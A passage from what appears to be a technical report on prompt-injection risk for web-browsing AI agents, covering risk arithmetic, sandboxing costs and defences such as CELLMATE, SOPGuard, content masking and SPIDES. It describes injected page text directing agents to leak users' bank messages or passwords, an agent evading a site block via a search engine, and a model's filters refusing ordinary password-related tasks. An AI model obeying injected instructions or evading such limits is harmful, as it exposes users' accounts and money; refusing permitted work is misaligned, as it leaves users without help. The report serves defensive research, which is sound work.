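| Share of pages with an injection | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00007 to 0.07 | 1,000 |
| Shown to the agent, compared with the scanner | Equally often | Three times as often | 0.007 to 0.02 | 3 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 31% | 0.0007 to 0.23 | 310 |
| Valuable access in reach | 13% | 100% | 0.001 to 0.007 | 8 |
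| Loss per compromise | $3 | $100,000 | No change | 33,000 |

Some of these limits are measured and others are guesses. One page in 10 million is roughly the rate for injections meant to make an agent run commands or reveal secrets. One in 10,000 is a guess for an agent that mostly browses social media or job boards. The $3 is the fake license fee, and the $100,000 represents someone's savings.

Loss varies far more than the share of malicious pages or an attack's chance of success. Two people with the same agent and the same habits can face very different risks because one of them has connected a brokerage account. Users can influence the share of malicious pages only by choosing where to send the agent, and the chance of success depends mostly on the developer.

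The errors in the factors also combine. Setting every factor except loss to its low value, and then to its high value, gives results that differ by a factor of nearly two billion, but the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent and each range is about equally likely to contain the true value, the combined range is still around 50,000-fold. With an estimate of 0.0073 compromises a year, the true rate might then be anywhere from one in 30,000 years to more than one a year.

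So the formula is poor at forecasting, but much better at comparing two versions of the same agent, because the factors they share cancel out. In the 2005 estimate, for instance, patching reduces the risk by the same proportion whether the agent opens 20 pages a day or 5,000.

### Chosen targets

An attacker who wants one particular person's money targets that person's agent directly instead of waiting for it to visit a malicious page. They send it an email, comment on a document it will read, or buy an advertisement it is likely to encounter. *N* and *m* then drop out of the formula, and the risk depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

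VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. The attack probably could not succeed in some cases, however many attempts the attacker made. Newer models resist repeated attempts better. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

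Targeted attacks on a few users can cause much of the total harm while the average risk stays low. If attackers pick 1,000 of the ten million users and succeed against half of them, they add 500 serious compromises to the 800 in the injection estimate. Just 0.01% of users then account for almost 40% of the harm, but the average risk per user rises only from 0.00008 to 0.00013 a year. The average therefore understates the risk to people attackers are likely to target, such as bank employees.

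### Shared failures and clusters

A success rate of 1% can mean that each injection has about a 1% chance of working on any given agent, or that one injection in a hundred works on every copy of the agent. Agents that run the same model behind the same safeguards are probably closer to the second case.

If a company runs ten million agents that fail independently, the yearly total of compromises will almost always be within about a thousand of 73,000, but if the agents fail together, the company might see none for 99 years and 7.3 million in the hundredth.

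The same attack can work on different products too. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) describes LayerX's June demonstration, in which researchers presented their request as a game with made-up rules and all six tools leaked data. HUMAN Security attributed 40.7% of agent traffic in August 2026 to Comet and 19.8% to ChatGPT Agent, so an attack that worked on both would cover about 60% of the agent traffic it sees.

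Injected pages also cluster on a few sites, so fewer agents would encounter them, but those that do would encounter more. At the measured rate of one page in 124,000, an agent would meet about 0.6 injected pages a year. If each page were an independent draw, 45% of agents would meet at least one. But participants in the *Mind2Web 2* study opened about 14 pages on each site, and at that ratio a year's 73,000 pages would come from roughly 5,300 site visits. With injections on one host in 87,000, at most about 6% of agents would visit an affected site in a year. This estimate treats sites as random choices from the archive. An agent that keeps returning to the same shops would see fewer new sites, and one that works through job boards might face a much higher risk.

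### Checking the estimate against real incidents

In 2012, Royal also multiplied separate shares to estimate how many attacks would succeed, and his estimate agreed with the success rates in attackers' own control panels. That supports estimating *w* this way for exploits, but attackers have not left comparable records for injections.

Public evidence of hijacked agents is too sparse to test the injection estimate closely. Most of the publicised cases seem to be demonstrations by researchers, and Google concluded from its scan that attackers had not yet used the published techniques at scale. This evidence fits the estimate, but it would also fit one ten times lower or higher. Of the 73,000 compromises that the estimate predicts, about 99% would be things like a spoiled summary, which hardly anyone would report. The other 800 would be about two a day across ten million users, and a victim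 who found money missing might never suspect the agent.

Broader fraud figures don't help much. In 2025, HUMAN Security flagged an average of 402,000 attempts per organisation to compromise accounts after login, more than four times as many as the year before. That figure covers attacks by any method and doesn't separate out those that began with a hijacked agent. Insurance claims would be more useful if insurers recorded whether an agent was involved, because they would show how often losses happen and how large they are.

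Developers can best test the estimate because they have the logs. If a company checked 10,000 agents for a year, it should find about 73 obeyed injections, enough to tell whether the prediction was roughly right. It should expect only 0.8 serious ones, so finding none would prove little. To measure the serious cases with similar precision, it would need to check almost a million agents for a year.

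## What does it cost to run each visit in a disposable machine, and what does that contain?

Running each task in a fresh virtual machine costs an agent's operator well under a cent at ordinary cloud prices, and the machine starts in less than a second. The early crawlers spent much longer on each page because they had to wait for an attack and confirm it. Discarding the machine removes any malware on it, so the operator doesn't have to detect the malware first. But a hostile page can still misuse the user's logins while the machine is running, and discarding the machine also logs the user out.

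### What the crawlers paid per page

Microsoft's HoneyMonkey checked 500 to 700 pages per computer per day when it opened each page in its own virtual machine. It waited two minutes on each page, which alone limited a computer to 720 pages a day. At 600 pages a day, each page took 2.4 minutes, including about 24 seconds for restarting the virtual machine and other overhead.

Wang and colleagues chose a two-minute wait after extensive experiments. With a shorter wait, some attacks would not have got far enough for HoneyMonkey to detect them. Opening too many pages at once also caused missed attacks, because it slowed the computer down.

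Opening as many as ten pages at once in one virtual machine raised the rate to between 3,000 and 4,000 pages a day per computer, and later improvements raised it to 8,000. With the team's 20 computers, checking a million pages separately would have taken about 83 days, compared with about six at the highest rate.

Moshchuk and colleagues at the University of Washington used each virtual machine to open pages one after another until something suspicious happened or it had opened 100 pages. A page took 6.3 seconds on average, including a browser restart. About 5% of pages set off an alarm, which led to an anti-spyware scan that took another 108 seconds. The overall average was therefore 6.3 + 0.05 × 108 = 11.7 seconds per page. Each processor could run two virtual machines, so it processed 2 × 86,400 / 11.7 ≈ 14,769 pages a day.

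Much of this speed came from shortening the wait. Every delayed attack the team had seen in a drive-by download started within 15 seconds, and the virtual machine's accelerated clock covered those 15 seconds in one real second. An attacker could have evaded this with a longer delay, or by timing the attack on the server, whose clock ran normally.

Even in 2005, creating a clean virtual machine took only one or two of the 92 seconds the same team needed to test a downloaded program. Installing and running the program took 55 seconds, and scanning for spyware took 35. An agent's operator who only wants to contain attacks, not count them, can skip the waiting and the scanning.

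### Which page did it?

Sharing a machine saves time but makes it harder to tell which page attacked. If anything changed in a shared virtual machine, HoneyMonkey had to test every page in the batch again on its own. Let *p* be the share of pages that attack and *N* the number of pages in a batch. The first test costs 1/*N* of a visit per page, and the chance of having to repeat the whole batch is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Compared with testing every page separately, the average cost per page is

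*C* = 1/*N* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For batches of ten, this gives:

| Share of pages that attack | Cost per page, if a separate visit costs 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.071% (Microsoft's popular pages) | 0.11 |
| 1.28% (Microsoft's suspicious pages) | 0.22 |
| 10% (pages that Google's filter selected) | 0.75 |
| 30% | 1.07 |

The formula assumes that attacks are spread at random and that ten browsers run as fast as one. Batches save the most time when attacks are rare, and they are slower than separate visits when 30% of pages attack. The best batch size is roughly 1/√*p*, where *p* is the share of pages that attack. That is about nine for the suspicious pages and 38 for the popular ones, though a 2005 computer would have had trouble running 38 browsers at once.

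The second round of tests can be faster if the crawler splits up the batch instead of testing each page separately. *Application of divide-and-conquer algorithm paradigm to improve the detection speed* (Seifert, Komisarczuk and Welch, 2008) reports a considerable gain from doing this. If one page in a batch of 16 attacks, the crawler can find it in eight tests instead of 16 by testing both halves of the batch, then both halves of whichever half attacked, and so on. Neither method works on a page that shows its attack to each IP address only once a day, as some cloaking software allows, because the page looks harmless when the crawler returns.

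Moshchuk and colleagues opened one page at a time, so they usually knew at once which page was malicious. But an undetected attack leaves the machine compromised for the pages that follow. If such an attack is equally likely on any of the *k* pages a machine opens, it affects (*k* − 1)/2 later pages on average, which is 49.5 for a machine that opens 100 pages and 4.5 for one that opens ten.

For a crawler, this means a few wrong results, but one of an agent's later pages could be the user's mailbox. A new machine for every task is therefore a sensible minimum, and an agent that has been reading unfamiliar sites would be safer starting another before it opens an important account.

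### Testing a page before the user opens it

The Washington team then used the same method to protect people as they browsed. *SpyProxy* (Moshchuk, Bragin and colleagues, 2007) describes a proxy, a server that fetches pages for the user. If a page contained no code, SpyProxy passed it on immediately. That would have applied to 54.8% of the HTML pages that people in the team's department requested over 17 hours. SpyProxy opened all other pages in a virtual machine first and blocked any that set off the alarms the team had used in its crawl.

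The proxy's check raised the median time before a page began to appear from 0.2 seconds to 0.8. An earlier version took 2.4 seconds because it held back the whole page until the virtual machine had finished processing it. The faster version released each part as soon as the virtual machine had displayed it without trouble. It also cached recent results and used each virtual machine for 50 requests.

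SpyProxy blocked all 100 attack pages in the team's test and raised false alarms on 4 of 1,909 requests for safe pages. Each page took 0.35 seconds of processor time, so the team estimated that one processor could serve about 820 people who each opened 100 pages in a working day.

A delay of 0.6 seconds would matter little to an agent, because its model often takes longer than that to choose an action. But the page runs twice, and it may behave differently the second time. A script that attacked at random on half of its runs would get past SpyProxy half the time, and a page that recognised the virtual machine could get past it more often. SpyProxy also didn't check what a page did after the user clicked something, which is a serious gap for agents because they click so often.

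Moshchuk and colleagues considered running the page only once, in the virtual machine, and sending the user a picture of the result, an approach known as remote browser isolation. They rejected it because it would separate the browser from everything else on the user's computer. That objection matters less for agents. A hosted agent that works from screenshots already has this arrangement, with a model viewing the picture instead of a person. An exploit is then confined to the remote machine, but a prompt injection still reaches the model because its text appears in the picture.

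### What a disposable machine costs now

Containers are cheaper to run than virtual machines, but all the containers on a server share one kernel, the core of the operating system. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that a single flaw in that kernel can expose every customer on the server. Agent platforms therefore often use microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that each have their own kernel. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) gives E2B and Amazon's AgentCore as examples.

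Firecracker, the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service, starts a machine in about 125 milliseconds and adds about 3 MB of memory for each one, according to *The Computer System Trail* (2026). An operator can hide that delay by keeping a few machines ready. At 100 new machines a second, or 8.6 million a day, an average of 12.5 machines are starting at once (100 × 0.125), so 13 spare machines are enough. An experimental system in *Offering Microsecond-Scale Cross-VM Core Elasticity on Colocated Lightweight Virtual Machines* (2026) starts in under two milliseconds, but the test program only printed "Hello World".

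A browser needs far more memory than that. *TrEnv-X* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured six agents in Firecracker. The three simple ones used between 74 and 199 MB, and the three with browsers used more than 1,000 MB each. Isolation caused part of the difference. For the blog-summarising agent, the virtual machine and its host server each kept about 500 MB of the same files in memory.

The table gives their measurements for the agents with browsers. The last column applies the Lambda price they quote, $0.0000167 per gigabyte per second.

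| Task | Duration | Memory | Processor time | Cost of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose products in an online shop | 141 s | 1.08 GB | 10.3 s | 0.25 cents |
| Collect and summarise blogs | 193 s | 1.25 GB | 56.8 s | 0.40 cents |
| Build a browser game | 107 s | 1.39 GB | 7.5 s | 0.25 cents |

Twenty shopping tasks a day would cost about $18.50 a year at this rate. Lambda rents out general computing, and a company that offers ready-made browsers may well charge more. Nearly all of the $18.50 pays for running a browser, which a hosted agent has to do anyway. Starting a new machine for each task adds the 125 milliseconds, plus up to 600 more to set up its network when many machines start at once. The total is about 0.5% of the shopping task's duration, not counting the browser's launch time.

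These amounts are small for one user, but they matter to an operator with millions of users. Huang and colleagues found that the machine accounted for up to 42% of an agent's total cost, with the model making up the rest. Memory is the main constraint, because the platform reserves it for the whole task even though the agent spends much of that time waiting for the model. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that on servers with 8 to 16 GB of memory, only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded without careful memory management, because memory ran out.

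Wu and colleagues cut memory use 34% to 45% by having the virtual machine report to the server which memory it no longer needed, but tasks took 1% to 5% longer. They tested programming agents, so the savings could be different for browsers.

Some ways of saving money weaken the isolation. Huang and colleagues let about ten agents share one browser, each with its own tabs, but only for tasks without sensitive data, because the agents might also share cookies. Sharing a browser among logged-in agents would bring back the shared pools in which one exploit can reach many users.

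Operators also save time by starting machines from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine. Normally, the operating system places a program's code and data at random positions in memory so that attackers can't predict where they are. Huang and colleagues point out that all machines started from the same snapshot share the same positions. An attacker who learned them from their own agent's machine might therefore know them for everyone else's.

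Separating websites inside a single browser uses fewer resources than giving each visit its own machine. When Chrome introduced site isolation on desktop computers in 2018, ordinary users, who had several tabs open, saw the browser's total memory use rise by 9% to 13%, and pages took at most about 2% longer to show their first content. With only one page open, as an agent in a fresh machine often has, memory use rose by 4% to 89%, depending largely on how many other sites the page included. Site isolation is still worth having in that case, since one page can contain both the user's private information and a stranger's advertisement.

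### Restricting the browser inside the machine

An operator can also limit what the browser can do to its machine. SEChrome, the open-source tool from Li and Wang, checks system calls, a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It blocks the browser from reading files or running programs that aren't on an approved list.

SEChrome has two versions. One filters system calls inside the kernel. The other uses process tracing, in which a separate program stops the browser to inspect its calls. Li and Wang measured how much each slowed down Chrome 143:

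| Benchmark | Kernel filtering | Process tracing |
|---|---|---|
| General web use (Speedometer) | 0.69% | 33.10% |
| Graphics (MotionMark) | 0.05% | 23.72% |
| JavaScript and WebAssembly (JetStream) | 1.82% | 11.31% |

Kernel filtering adds almost no overhead, but it needs a broad administrative permission that some managed container services don't grant. Process tracing needs no special permission, and its slowdown matters less for an agent than for a person. The shopping agent used the processor for 10.3 of its 141 seconds, so if all that processor work took a third longer, the task would take about 2% longer.

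Li and Wang report that SEChrome stopped every attack they tried on older versions of Chrome, and they list five of the flaws. In four cases, it limited the attacker to harmless files or commands. The fifth attack failed because they had switched off the part of Chrome that contained the flaw, so that result supports switching features off rather than SEChrome's filter. These were known exploits, and an attacker who studied SEChrome might find a way around it. The browser also has to be able to send web requests, so SEChrome probably wouldn't detect an attacker sending a stolen cookie in one.

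An operator can switch off browser features at startup without extra software. About 16% of Chrome's high-severity flaws from 2023 to 2025 involved WebGL, which draws 3D graphics, or other use of the graphics processor. Another 23% involved the just-in-time compiler, which speeds up JavaScript by turning it into machine code as it runs. Disabling both avoids nearly 40% of these flaws.

Disabling features protects less well against an attacker who has several exploits to choose from. If each exploit independently has a 39% chance of depending on a disabled feature, the operator stops an attacker with one exploit 39% of the time, but an attacker with three only 6% of the time (0.39³).

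Disabling browser features also limits what the agent can do on the web. Without WebGL, some maps and product viewers won't work, and without the compiler, pages that rely heavily on JavaScript become slow. Li and Wang also recommend disabling video calls and the PDF viewer, but an agent that handles bills may need to read PDFs. Missing features also make the browser easier to fingerprint, and a site might mistake it for an unwanted bot.

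These restrictions suit a retrieval crawler best, since it mostly needs text. An agent that has to work on any site could start with the features off and open a second, less restricted machine when a page fails. The operator would have to limit when the agent can do this, because an attacker could make a page fail on purpose to reach the less restricted machine.

### What wiping the machine removes

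A disposable machine is most effective against malware designed to persist. Deleting the machine also deletes any program the attacker installed there, even one that no scanner would have recognised. A page designed to use up all the memory or run forever is also harmless if the operator limits each machine's memory and running time.

Before the machine is deleted, a compromised browser could still do a lot, such as scan the company's internal network within seconds if the machine can reach it. Li and Wang advise operators to put browsers in a separate network zone that can reach the internet but no internal service. They also suggest testing the separation by trying to contact the company's databases and the cloud provider's metadata service from inside the container. The test is worth repeating after every network change, because a mistake in the rules wouldn't affect ordinary browsing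 and might go unnoticed.

Li and Wang also recommend making the file system read-only, except for temporary folders held only in memory. This matters most when tasks have to share a machine, because it makes it harder for one task to leave anything behind for the next.

| What the attacker does | Does deleting the machine help? |
|---|---|
| Installs malware on the machine | Yes, unless it has already broken out of the virtual machine |
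| Reaches the company's internal network | No, but network rules can block it |
| Copies a login cookie | No, the cookie works elsewhere until the site ends the session |
| Makes the agent send an email or buy something | No |
| Plants false information in the agent's memory | No, if the operator stores that memory outside the machine |

The last three rows describe attacks on a logged-in agent, and two of them don't require an exploit. Instructions injected into a page can cause the agent to forward a message from the user's mailbox even when the virtual machine works as intended, and deleting the machine afterward doesn't undo that. Wiping the machine was enough for honeyclients only because they had no accounts to misuse.

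### Wiping and staying logged in

A browser stays logged in by keeping cookies, and deleting the machine deletes them. The more often an operator wipes the machine, the more often somebody has to log in again.

Suppose an agent does 20 errands a day and opens ten pages for each, all on a site that requires a login. It would log in 200 times a day if every page got a new machine, or 20 times if every errand did. If the user has to approve each login, even 20 is a nuisance, and people who approve the same request all day tend to stop reading it. Some sites would also respond to frequent logins from new machines by sending codes to the user's phone or locking the account.

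If the operator saves the whole browser profile and loads it into the next machine, the cookies carry over, but so do any changes an attacker made to extensions, settings or data stored by websites. Saving only the cookies is safer, but it still carries over a bad login. In a Trail of Bits test, for example, a page signed the user in to the attacker's account.

A cleaner method is to log in on a new machine, take a snapshot before the machine opens any other site, and start each task from that snapshot. Nothing a hostile page did in an earlier task would be in it. The operator would have to protect the snapshots as carefully as passwords, because anyone who copied one could use the logins inside it. The operator would also have to make new snapshots as sessions expired.

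Even a clean snapshot protects only the start of a task. If the snapshot contains logins for the user's mailbox, shops and bank, the first hostile page the agent opens runs on the same machine as those logins.

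## How can an agent stay logged in without giving every page its access?

The safest arrangement is to give the agent only the logins its current task needs and have code outside the language model check how the agent uses them. In tests published in October 2026, the strictest design stopped every injection, and agents using it still completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. But those tests assumed a user who never approves a bad request, and most of the stricter designs also assume that no page has compromised the browser.

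### Fewer logins

The simplest design is a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's cookies, so it isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. If the agent follows an injected instruction to open the user's mailbox, the mail site shows a login page. This mode doesn't slow the agent down and needs no new software.

A logged-out agent can still leak anything the user has told it, because the details remain in its interaction history. It can also be fooled by a fake shop or return a corrupted answer. If it runs on the user's computer, an exploit that escapes the browser sandbox may reach the files where the user's regular browser stores its cookies.

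In HUMAN Security's traffic data, only about an eighth of agent activity involved an account, so most pages would work logged out. The share of tasks that could be completed logged out is probably smaller, since a single task may involve comparing prices on twenty pages and then checking out once. An agent could compare prices while logged out, then buy the chosen product in a new logged-in session with an empty history.

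A separate browser profile is the next step up. Browsers keep cookies, saved passwords and extensions separately for each profile, so a user can create one for the agent and log in there only to a few accounts, such as a supermarket and a calendar. The agent then can't use the user's other logins. The user can go further and give the agent its own mailbox, or a payment card with a low limit. The main drawback is the time it takes to set up the accounts and decide which ones the agent needs.

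A separate profile protects the other accounts from a hijacked model, but not from an exploit that escapes the sandbox, because such an exploit usually runs with the user's own permissions and can read the other profiles' files. The case for both designs is that a page can't misuse a login the browser doesn't have, though this rests more on argument than on measurement.

### Passwords the model never sees

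A credential broker is a program, usually a password manager, that holds the user's passwords and enters them for the agent. When the agent reaches a login page, the broker compares the page's address with the one saved with the password. If they match, it fills in the password, sometimes after asking the user. OpenAI's dots can log in this way. In Chrome, the model has no direct access to stored passwords, and the browser asks the user before the agent signs in with one, according to Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini’s Agentic Browsing*.

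An injection can't get the model to reveal a password it never received. The address check also withholds the password from a copy of a bank's login page at a different address, even if the copy fools the model.

The broker also has to keep the password hidden after filling it in, because some agents can read passwords displayed as dots. With such an agent, the broker should submit the form before the agent looks at the page again, or remove the field from what the agent sees.

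The open session remains the larger weakness, so a broker helps most when the agent logs out after each task and the broker logs it back in for the next.

### Asking the user

Many agents ask for confirmation before a risky action. Chrome asks before its agent opens banking or medical sites, makes a purchase or sends a message, according to Particle.news. This works only if the user reads the request and can tell whether it is safe to approve.

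There is little direct evidence on how well people review agents' requests for approval. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose trust labels for the tools that websites offer to agents. They propose asking the user only about tools in the riskiest of three classes, arguing that more frequent questions would cause fatigue. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a design that relies on approvals, but with a simulated, perfect user who always rejected the attacker's requests.

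In testing, SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. A real user whose agent does 20 such tasks a day would see about 37 requests daily, or 13,400 a year. At the rate of injected pages found in recent scans, an agent that opens 200 pages a day would encounter one about 0.7 times a year, so the user would approve roughly 18,000 harmless requests for every injected page. Few people would keep reading the requests carefully. The real number of requests may be lower, because the test tasks involved more private data than ordinary browsing does.

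A narrower rule, requiring approval only for actions on parts of a page that came from a third party, would interrupt people much less. Iqbal found that an agent following this rule would never have asked for approval on 979 of 1,091 ordinary tasks (90%). In 58 of the other 112, it would have asked about a cookie-consent dialog.

A useful approval request states exactly what will happen, such as "send this text to this address" or "pay $399 to this site". It must also appear where neither the page nor an extension can click it. Even then, a user who expects to buy a watch may approve a purchase from a fake shop without checking the address.

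### Limits on which sites the agent may use

Chrome's agent has two further layers, which Google described in December 2025. One model plans the actions, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each one serves the user's goal. The critic sees only a description of the action, not the web page, so a page can't inject instructions into it directly. According to 9to5Google, the planner tries again if the critic rejects an action, and Chrome returns control to the user after repeated failures.

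The other layer, Agent Origin Sets, limits which sites the agent may use for a task. According to TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025), the agent can read some sites but not act on them, and can both read and act on others. An agent shopping for shoes would then be unable to reach the user's mailbox.

These limits are based on origin, but Iqbal shows that origin doesn't reliably indicate who wrote a part of a page. When an advertiser's script adds a button to a shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. Across 1,270 real pages, the browser's normal records missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome could read a frame from another site, so the limits either weren't active in the version they tested or didn't cover that case.

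However, the critic has no access to the page, so it can't detect signs that a shop is fake. It could approve buying a watch from a good copy of Walmart's site because the purchase fits the user's request.

SOPGuard applies the same-origin policy to what the agent reads and writes. Wang and colleagues, who created the SOPBench tests, built it into BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the page's origin. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, its model identifies the earlier data it drew on, and the new text inherits that data's labels. If the agent then tries to type text into a page with a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user.

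SOPGuard reduced violations on SOPBench to zero. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without SOPGuard, but they took 2% to 6% longer. The labels depend on the model correctly tracing where its own text came from. The two stronger models did this well even with data from ten origins, scoring at least 0.955 on a scale where 1 means every set of labels was correct. SOPGuard doesn't check for leaks within one site or for harmful actions that move no data between sites.

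### Rules on web requests

A rule about clicks is hard to write because the same click can open a message or delete it. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) show how such a rule can fail. They blocked an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

CELLMATE instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites. Almost anything an agent does to an account eventually becomes a request, and requests have fairly clear meanings. For example, on GitLab, a code-sharing site, one particular request always adds a login key to the account, whichever button triggered it.

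Each website publishes an "agent sitemap" that lists its important requests and what they do. The site or another trusted party also writes a set of permissions, such as "view the cart" or "place an order of up to a chosen amount". When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the fewest permissions the task needs. The model sees only the user's request and the list of permissions, so no web page can influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then blocks everything else on those sites, as well as any site that isn't on the list.

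The permissions need careful wording. An agent allowed to place an order under $50 could place two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also count how often the agent has used a permission.

Meng and colleagues tested the design without a model, using 12 scripts that tried to do what an attacker might want on GitLab, such as deleting projects and stealing access keys. CELLMATE blocked all 12. This is a fair test of whether the blocking works, but every script attempted something the permissions forbade. The design can't stop an attacker from misusing a permitted action, such as posting a harmful comment when the agent is allowed to comment.

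Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load, which matters little when the model is much slower than the page. Three leading models chose exactly the right permissions for at least 94% of tasks in each category. When they were wrong, they sometimes granted too much and sometimes left out a permission the task needed. Meng and colleagues don't report how many tasks an agent completed under these rules.

### Hiding untrusted content

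An agent can't obey an injection it never reads, but detecting injections so that the agent can avoid them has not worked well. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. One missed at most 1% of the injected pages but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the type of site.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, hide all content that the site's owner can't vouch for, malicious or not. The agent sees a placeholder such as "user comment" in place of a comment. If it needs to know something about the comment, it asks a separate, quarantined model, which can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or an option from a fixed list. The quarantined model therefore can't pass on an instruction such as "log in again at this address".

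With masking, the agent completed about as many tasks on the researchers' ten test websites as it did without it, but cost 5% to 84% more to run. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the pages had less clutter. None of the strengthened injections in their security test succeeded. But an agent restricted to these answers can't report what a comment says. For such tasks, the researchers let the quarantined model return text if the user approves it first.

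An attacker can also make the quarantined model give a false answer of the right type. If the agent asks the model "Is this the repository the user wants?", a malicious repository's description may get the model to answer yes.

The masking also needs accurate labels. When a language model tried to find the untrusted parts of a page from its structure alone, it missed none of them on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. Iqbal notes that in one test a single wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%. *Prismata* (2026) similarly restricts what an agent sees and does according to who wrote each part of the page. It protects only against attacks that need more access than the user's task requires.

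Iqbal's own design, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element, so it needs no labels from the site. It then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a list of the actions chosen so far. The model can choose an action only on that element. A note that reads "click the other insurer's link" therefore has no effect, because the note isn't a link. INTACT also asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

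Iqbal tested this on copies of 1,091 real pages, with a model instructed to obey injections. A conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% led to a planned action, and those actions would still have needed the user's consent. Nearly all of the attacks in that 12.8% used bait, such as a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form.

Planning a page took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds. A language model that judged the plans rated only the conventional one adequate on 3.7% of tasks. The true figure could be higher, because the judge's verdict was uncertain for roughly a third of each planner's plans and Iqbal did not run any of them to the end.

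### Tracking where data came from and may go

SPIDES combines masking with rules about data. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, which should include every site where they have an account. Those sites label each part of their pages as trusted or untrusted and specify who may read it. For example, only the user and shop.com may read a card number saved on shop.com. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

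The agent starts with only trusted, public information and sees placeholders for the rest. It can ask a quarantined model to process hidden text, in which case the result stays hidden as well. It can also reveal the text to itself, but from then on its whole session carries the text's restrictions. These restrictions only ever get tighter. Before each action, SPIDES checks one or both of these conditions:

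- *P*<sub>T</sub> holds if nothing untrusted is in the agent's session or in the action's inputs.
- *P*<sub>F</sub> holds if the receiving site may read everything private in the session and in the text the agent is sending.

On a trusted site, clicking, navigating or submitting a form requires *P*<sub>T</sub>, because these actions could use the user's account. Filling in a form without submitting it requires *P*<sub>T</sub> or *P*<sub>F</sub>, and so does any action on an untrusted site. If the requirement isn't met, SPIDES asks the user.

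Suppose the agent has revealed a customer's review to itself and now wants to buy the product. It can type the card number into shop.com without approval because *P*<sub>F</sub> holds, but it needs the user's approval to click "Place order". If the review leads the agent to try typing the card number into another site, both conditions fail, and the user has to approve that too.

Zverev and colleagues compared the designs on 28 linked test websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst about the models. Whenever an injected instruction reached the agent's model, they let the attacker choose its next actions. The ranges cover five models:

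| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58–96% | 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53–73% | 58–93% |
| Content masking | 5–7% | 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67–86% |

The high attack rates follow from that assumption, so they are useful for comparing designs but not for predicting how often a real agent would fail. All the successful attacks against content masking used false data rather than instructions. The test included only six such attacks, and between 43% and 63% of them worked.

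SPIDES cost between $0.37 and $1.42 per task, roughly twice as much as an undefended agent. It usually completed fewer tasks, but with Claude Opus 5.5 it completed more (67% against 58%), because the model's safety filters had blocked some of the undefended agent's tasks for involving passwords, which SPIDES kept hidden.

### One task through two designs

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Summarise this article and email it to a colleague," and gives the colleague's address. An attacker has added a line to the article telling AI assistants to find the reader's latest message from their bank and send it to the attacker.

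CELLMATE rejects tasks that don't say which sites they involve, so the user first has to name the mail site. Before the agent reads anything, the model selects permission to read the news site and to send an email, and the user confirms. The agent then reads the article and may obey the injected line. When it tries to open the bank's message, the extension blocks the request if the mail site's permissions separate reading messages from sending them.

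A smaller request, such as an instruction to send the summary to a different address, would still succeed because the agent has permission to send email. To prevent this, the permission would have to name the colleague as the only recipient.

Under SPIDES, if the mail site is on the user's trusted list and the news site isn't, the agent sees only a placeholder for the article, which it passes to the quarantined model. That model reads the injected line but has no tools, so it can only write a summary, which may repeat the attacker's instruction. The summary is hidden from the agent at first, and SPIDES doesn't let the agent email it while it is hidden. The agent must first reveal the summary to itself, and from then on SPIDES treats its session as untrusted.

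The agent can still type the summary into an email, because the article was public, but it needs the user's approval to click "Send". If the summary repeats the instruction and the agent obeys it, opening the bank's message needs approval too, because that is a click on a trusted site. An attentive user would approve sending the email but refuse to let the agent open the bank's message. Even then, the summary might contain a false claim or a malicious link, and the colleague may trust it because it came from someone they know. If the user had asked only for a summary, SPIDES could have shown it without asking for approval.

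### Who writes the rules?

CELLMATE, content masking and SPIDES work best if websites describe or label their own content. Meng and colleagues point out that developers already maintain similar files for search engines and browser security. Iqbal replies that sites have been slow to adopt even established security measures, and that site owners don't always know what third-party scripts will add to a page.

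A company that makes an agentic browser could write the rules for the most visited sites. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules to cover each site they labelled by hand, and they cite a finding that half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains. Covering those domains would take roughly 45,000 to 90,000 rules, which is a lot to keep up to date but feasible for such a company. For the rest of the web, an agent would need a stricter default, such as browsing logged out.

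Sites will make labelling mistakes, so a design's default for unlabelled content matters. SPIDES assumes that unlabelled content on a trusted site is trustworthy and public, so if the site forgets to label its comment section, the agent treats the comments as if the site had written them.

### One site or several?

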